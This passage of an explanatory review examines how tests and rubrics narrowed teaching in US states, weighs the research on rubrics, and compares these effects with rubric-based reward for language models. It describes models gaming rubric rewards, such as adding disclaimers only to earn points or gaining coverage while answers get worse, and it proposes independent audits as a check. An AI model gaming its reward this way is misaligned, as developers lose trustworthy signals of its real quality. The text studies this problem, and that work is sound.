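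Surveys of teachers give more direct evidence about lessons. Washington State introduced standards in the 1990s and then phased in a test, the Washington Assessment of Student Learning. *The Effects of the Washington State Education Reform on Schools and Classrooms* (Stecher, Barron and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of about 150 principals and 400 teachers of writing and mathematics in the fourth and seventh grades. *Combining Surveys and Case Studies to Examine Standards-Based Education Reform* (Stecher and Borko, 2001), a preliminary draft, combines the results of a second survey, conducted in 2000, with visits to a few schools.

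Washington's writing test works almost like an experiment because it tested fourth- and seventh-graders on different pairs of genres. The state decided in 1999 that fourth-graders would write narrative and expository pieces (stories and explanations) and seventh-graders would write persuasive and expository ones. The table gives the percentage of teachers who covered each genre at least monthly in 2000 and the percentage who had increased their coverage since 1999.

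| Genre | Tested in | Covered, 4th grade | Covered, 7th grade | Increased, 4th grade | Increased, 7th grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 4th only | 76 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| Persuasive | 7th only | 29 | 59 | 32 | 50 |
| Expository | Both | 64 | 63 | 50 | 43 |
| Descriptive | Neither | 64 | 57 | 35 | 19 |

On average, 45% of teachers had increased their coverage of a genre that their grade's test included, compared with about 26% for a genre that it left out. The state's written standards called for a variety of forms in both grades, so the difference follows the test rather than the standards. These increases are better evidence than differences in coverage alone, which would prove little because younger children usually write more stories.

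Teachers in Washington also shifted time toward the tested subjects. In 2000, 59% of fourth-grade teachers said they had increased the time they spent on writing and on mathematics, and 40% to 50% said they had cut the time for social studies, science and art. The state had standards for all of these subjects but had not yet written tests for the ones that lost time. When asked whether they taught mainly to the standards or mainly to the test, two-thirds of teachers placed themselves nearer the test. In *School and Classroom Practices in Washington State*, Stecher and Chun (2001) concluded from the two surveys that the test was more salient to teachers than the standards were.

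Teachers may report their own lessons inaccurately. More time on writing also isn't a loss in itself, and a legislature that thinks children write badly might want this change. The survey shows how teachers spent lesson time, but not whether pupils became better writers or learned less science.

### Lessons built on the rubric

Vermont gave its rubric a more central role than Washington did. In the early 1990s the state assessed mathematics partly through portfolios. Each pupil collected five to seven of their best pieces from the year, and teachers from elsewhere scored every piece from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, four about problem solving and three about communication. For *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, Stecher and Mitchell (1995) interviewed 20 fourth-grade teachers about how they taught.

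The teachers named 20 problem-solving skills that they tried to teach, but only three appeared on more than half of their lists. The seven most common were all strategies that the rubric addresses. One teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Teachers also preferred problems that let pupils score well on all seven criteria, and said they rejected otherwise useful ones that didn't.

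Three of the 20 teachers volunteered that some criteria drew unnatural or inappropriate responses from children. To get the top score for understanding a problem, a pupil had to identify special factors that might affect the outcome before starting work. Another criterion rewarded pupils for extending their solution to more complicated situations. A good problem solver may do both, but a child can also write an extra sentence just to earn the points, much as a model can add a disclaimer for the same reason.

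Teachers could also raise scores in ways that changed what the scores meant. A substantial minority set a similar but simpler problem first, so that the portfolio problem would not be too unfamiliar. Seventy per cent gave individual help, such as reading the problem aloud or writing down a child's answer. Stecher and Mitchell consider both practices entirely reasonable as teaching. But the portfolio was supposed to show how a pupil handles an unfamiliar problem, and it can't show that once the pupil has practised enough similar ones.

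The same study found large benefits. Teachers said the programme had taught them that mathematics is more than computation, and they gave pupils far more problems to solve than before. About 40% of the teachers struggled to define problem solving and fell back on terms from the rubric. For teachers who were unsure what problem solving was, the rubric offered a usable definition. Stecher and Mitchell suspect that this uncertainty was also why they relied on it so heavily.

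A teacher who understands a subject well can treat the criteria as a partial description of good work, while one who doesn't may have only the criteria to judge by. The study was too small to test this explanation, and it found almost no differences linked to teaching experience or training.

Washington's teachers used rubrics in a similar way. Half or more of the writing teachers taught rubric-based approaches at least weekly to prepare pupils for the test. As the test approached, the share of fourth-grade teachers who spent at least four hours a week preparing for the mathematics test rose from 6% in November to 35% in April.

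Stecher and Borko describe three elementary schools that state and local educators had recommended as exemplary. Teachers there worked on communication and reasoning all year, without increasing preparation just before the test. The test mostly didn't narrow what they taught, but one teacher concentrated on the two tested genres, and another dropped a favourite unit on the Iditarod, an Alaskan sled-dog race, because it no longer fitted the plan.

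Kentucky tried to avoid the faults of multiple-choice tests by using more demanding tasks. It gave money to schools that improved and planned sanctions for those that didn't. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) compared the resulting gains with other test data and concluded that they were substantially inflated. In an earlier survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

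Yet many Kentucky teachers hardly changed their teaching. ASCD's *What You Assess May Not Be What You Get* reports Vitali's finding that teachers liked the new assessments and felt pressure to adapt, but did not know how to teach to them and lacked the time to learn. This is compatible with the inflated gains, because practising a test's format takes less skill than teaching pupils to reason. Rewarding something difficult may mainly produce more of the easier things that also raise the score.

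### Work that meets the criteria but isn't good

Surveys and test scores give little evidence of the quality of individual pieces of work, which Linda Mabry addressed directly in *Writing to the Rubric* (1999). She argued that rubrics for state writing tests standardize the writing as well as the marking. States adopt them so that different markers will give the same essay the same score, but teachers then teach the features that the rubric names, and pupils learn to supply them. An essay can have all of those features and still have little substance.

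Harry Torrance's *Assessment as Learning?* (2007) describes a related problem in colleges and workplace training in England. Tutors gave students explicit criteria, coached them on each one and commented on drafts until the work qualified. More students succeeded as a result, but Torrance objects that so much help can take the challenge out of learning and replace learning with "criteria compliance". A student who meets a criterion after detailed coaching may not be able to meet it alone, which is also the difficulty with Vermont's portfolios.

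Royce Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) describes how university teachers who grade criterion by criterion sometimes find that the total contradicts their view of the whole work. An experienced marker can find a piece mediocre even though it does well on every criterion, or brilliant even though it scores modestly on several. Sadler argues that this happens because the list of criteria can never include everything that matters, the criteria overlap, and the importance of one quality may depend on what else is in the work.

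Sadler therefore recommends judging the whole first and then naming the criteria that explain the judgement, including some that nobody had listed in advance. Implicit aggregation still starts from a fixed rubric. Under Sadler's approach, a student who learns the criteria only after being graded has less guidance while doing the work, and a marker with no fixed list can more easily be unfair or inconsistent.

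None of the three measured how often these failures occur. Mabry and Sadler argue mainly from examples and experience, and Torrance's case studies have no comparison group of students without explicit criteria. All three show that students can meet the criteria without producing good work, and explain how this happens. To find out whether rubrics usually help or harm, researchers have to compare students who have them with students who don't.

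### Trials of giving students rubrics

*Putting Rubrics to the Test* (Andrade, Du and Wang, 2008) compared two groups of elementary school pupils. One group read a model essay, listed what made it good, received a written rubric and used it to assess their own first drafts. The comparison group also listed the qualities of a good essay and reviewed their drafts, but without the model or the rubric. The first group wrote better essays, overall and on individual criteria. The design can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the model essay.

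Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues combined 21 studies of academic performance in a 2023 meta-analysis, *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy*. The average effect of rubrics on performance was 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. Effects on students' confidence and on how they managed their own learning were smaller and much less certain, because few studies had measured them.

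These results are evidence against the claim that rubrics generally make students' work worse. They are weaker evidence against Mabry and Sadler, because a study that scores work on the rubric's own criteria, as Andrade and colleagues' did, can't detect the loss of a quality that those criteria omit. Similarly, the weighted-sum policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained on coverage while its appropriateness fell. Researchers could test for such losses more thoroughly by also asking readers who had never seen the rubric which essays they preferred.

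In their earlier *A Critical Review of the Arguments Against the Use of Rubrics* (2020), Panadero and Jonsson found that much of the criticism relied on personal experience or anecdote, and that some of it assumed a narrow kind of rubric or one particular use, such as marking a state test. They respond to the charge of narrowing by arguing that the effect depends on how teachers use a rubric. A teacher can discuss the criteria with a class and revise them, and a rubric can include broad qualities as well as items that are easy to tick off.

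This is largely persuasive for ordinary classrooms but less reassuring about state tests, where teachers can't revise the criteria and the evidence of score inflation is more than anecdotal. But when the Center on Education Policy studied six schools in Washington State, teachers credited the state test's extended written answers with making pupils better writers and better at explaining their thinking (Education Week, 2009). They also said the test had brought extra help to pupils whom schools had often ignored, such as those learning English. A statewide survey from about the same time had suggested the opposite.

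### What separates the good results from the bad

No study has varied stakes, predictability and detail one at a time, so explanations for the mixed results rely on comparing programmes that differ in many ways.

The stakes were high in every case where a second test exposed inflated gains, but a rubric can redirect teaching without high stakes. Vermont attached no serious consequences to its portfolio scores at the time, though teachers expected it might, and the rubric still determined which skills and problems they chose. Stakes probably affect the shortcuts people take more than whether they pay attention to the criteria.

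A pass mark can also change which pupils get attention. *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* (Blazar and Pollard, 2017) mentions the concern that teachers focus on "bubble" pupils, who are just below the mark, and give other pupils less attention. If a school's result depends only on how many pupils pass, extra teaching for a pupil who is certain to pass or certain to fail doesn't improve that result. These pupils are like the criteria in a rubric reward that a model always meets or cannot meet.

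The evidence for predictability is clearer, because Washington's teachers gave more attention to the genres tested in their own grade. Texas published its questions after each test and wrote very similar ones for the next. Rotating the content would weaken the incentive to skip topics. In the invented example with 40 standards, choosing the tested ones at random each year would make every standard worth 2.5% of the points on average, so teachers could not expect one lesson to earn more points than another.

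*Rubric Dropout* uses a similar idea, but it selects only from the original list of criteria, whereas a state that rotates its tests can cover standards that last year's test left out.

The kind of preparation also matters. Blazar and Pollard describe the argument that preparing pupils for a demanding test, built around realistic tasks, could lead teachers to improve their lessons. The Vermont teachers who discovered problem solving through the portfolios support this, but Kentucky's experience suggests that demanding tasks aren't enough by themselves. The difference may be whether practising for the test requires the skill it is meant to measure. Pupils can hardly prepare for an essay test without writing essays, but they can learn the phrases a rubric rewards much faster than they can learn to argue.

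There is less evidence on the effects of detailed rubrics and holistic marking. Detail gives unsure teachers and pupils more guidance, but it also gives them more to comply with. In Kentucky, markers judged each writing portfolio as a whole and treated audience and purpose as the most important quality. The state also required some pieces from classes other than English so that pupils would write more in every subject. Kentucky's inflated score gains aren't evidence against holistic marking, because the state's overall scores combined portfolios with other kinds of assessment.

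### How far the comparison with models goes

Science and social studies declined in Washington because the school week has a fixed length, and an extra hour of writing means an hour less of something else. The schools are good evidence that neglected tasks lose out when time is fixed, as Wang and Huang's model assumes, but they don't show that a model in training faces a similar limit.

Teachers also know the rubric in advance and can change their lessons the next day, whereas a policy must find rewarded behaviour through sampling. But it can try far more answers during training than a class could write. Kentucky's teachers, who wanted to adapt but didn't know how, were much like a policy with a criterion it can't reach.

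People also have their own goals. The teachers in the exemplary Washington schools studied the test results closely but kept teaching things the test left out, presumably because they cared whether children could write. In an ordinary training run, only the reward or a KL penalty protects a policy's existing good habits. In this respect, the risk is probably greater for models than the school evidence suggests, since a person who finds a worthless way to earn points may refuse to use it.

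The good results from classroom trials transfer least well to model training. In those trials, students read the criteria and used them to revise a draft, so they may have learned something new from the rubric. The closest match in model training is putting the criteria in the prompt, as *RuACT* does with its hints, rather than rewarding answers that meet them. An effect of 0.45 standard deviations from showing students a rubric is therefore no reason to expect a similar improvement from using one to reward a model.

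The method of checking for score inflation transfers more directly to model training. Klein and colleagues recommend audit testing, in which a state occasionally gives pupils a separate test to see whether gains on the official one are real. The physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provided the same check on medical policies. An audit stops being independent once people start preparing for it. Test C was a useful check in 1990 partly because the district had stopped teaching to it four years earlier. Similarly, a developer who adds an audit's criteria to the reward will need a different audit for the next run.
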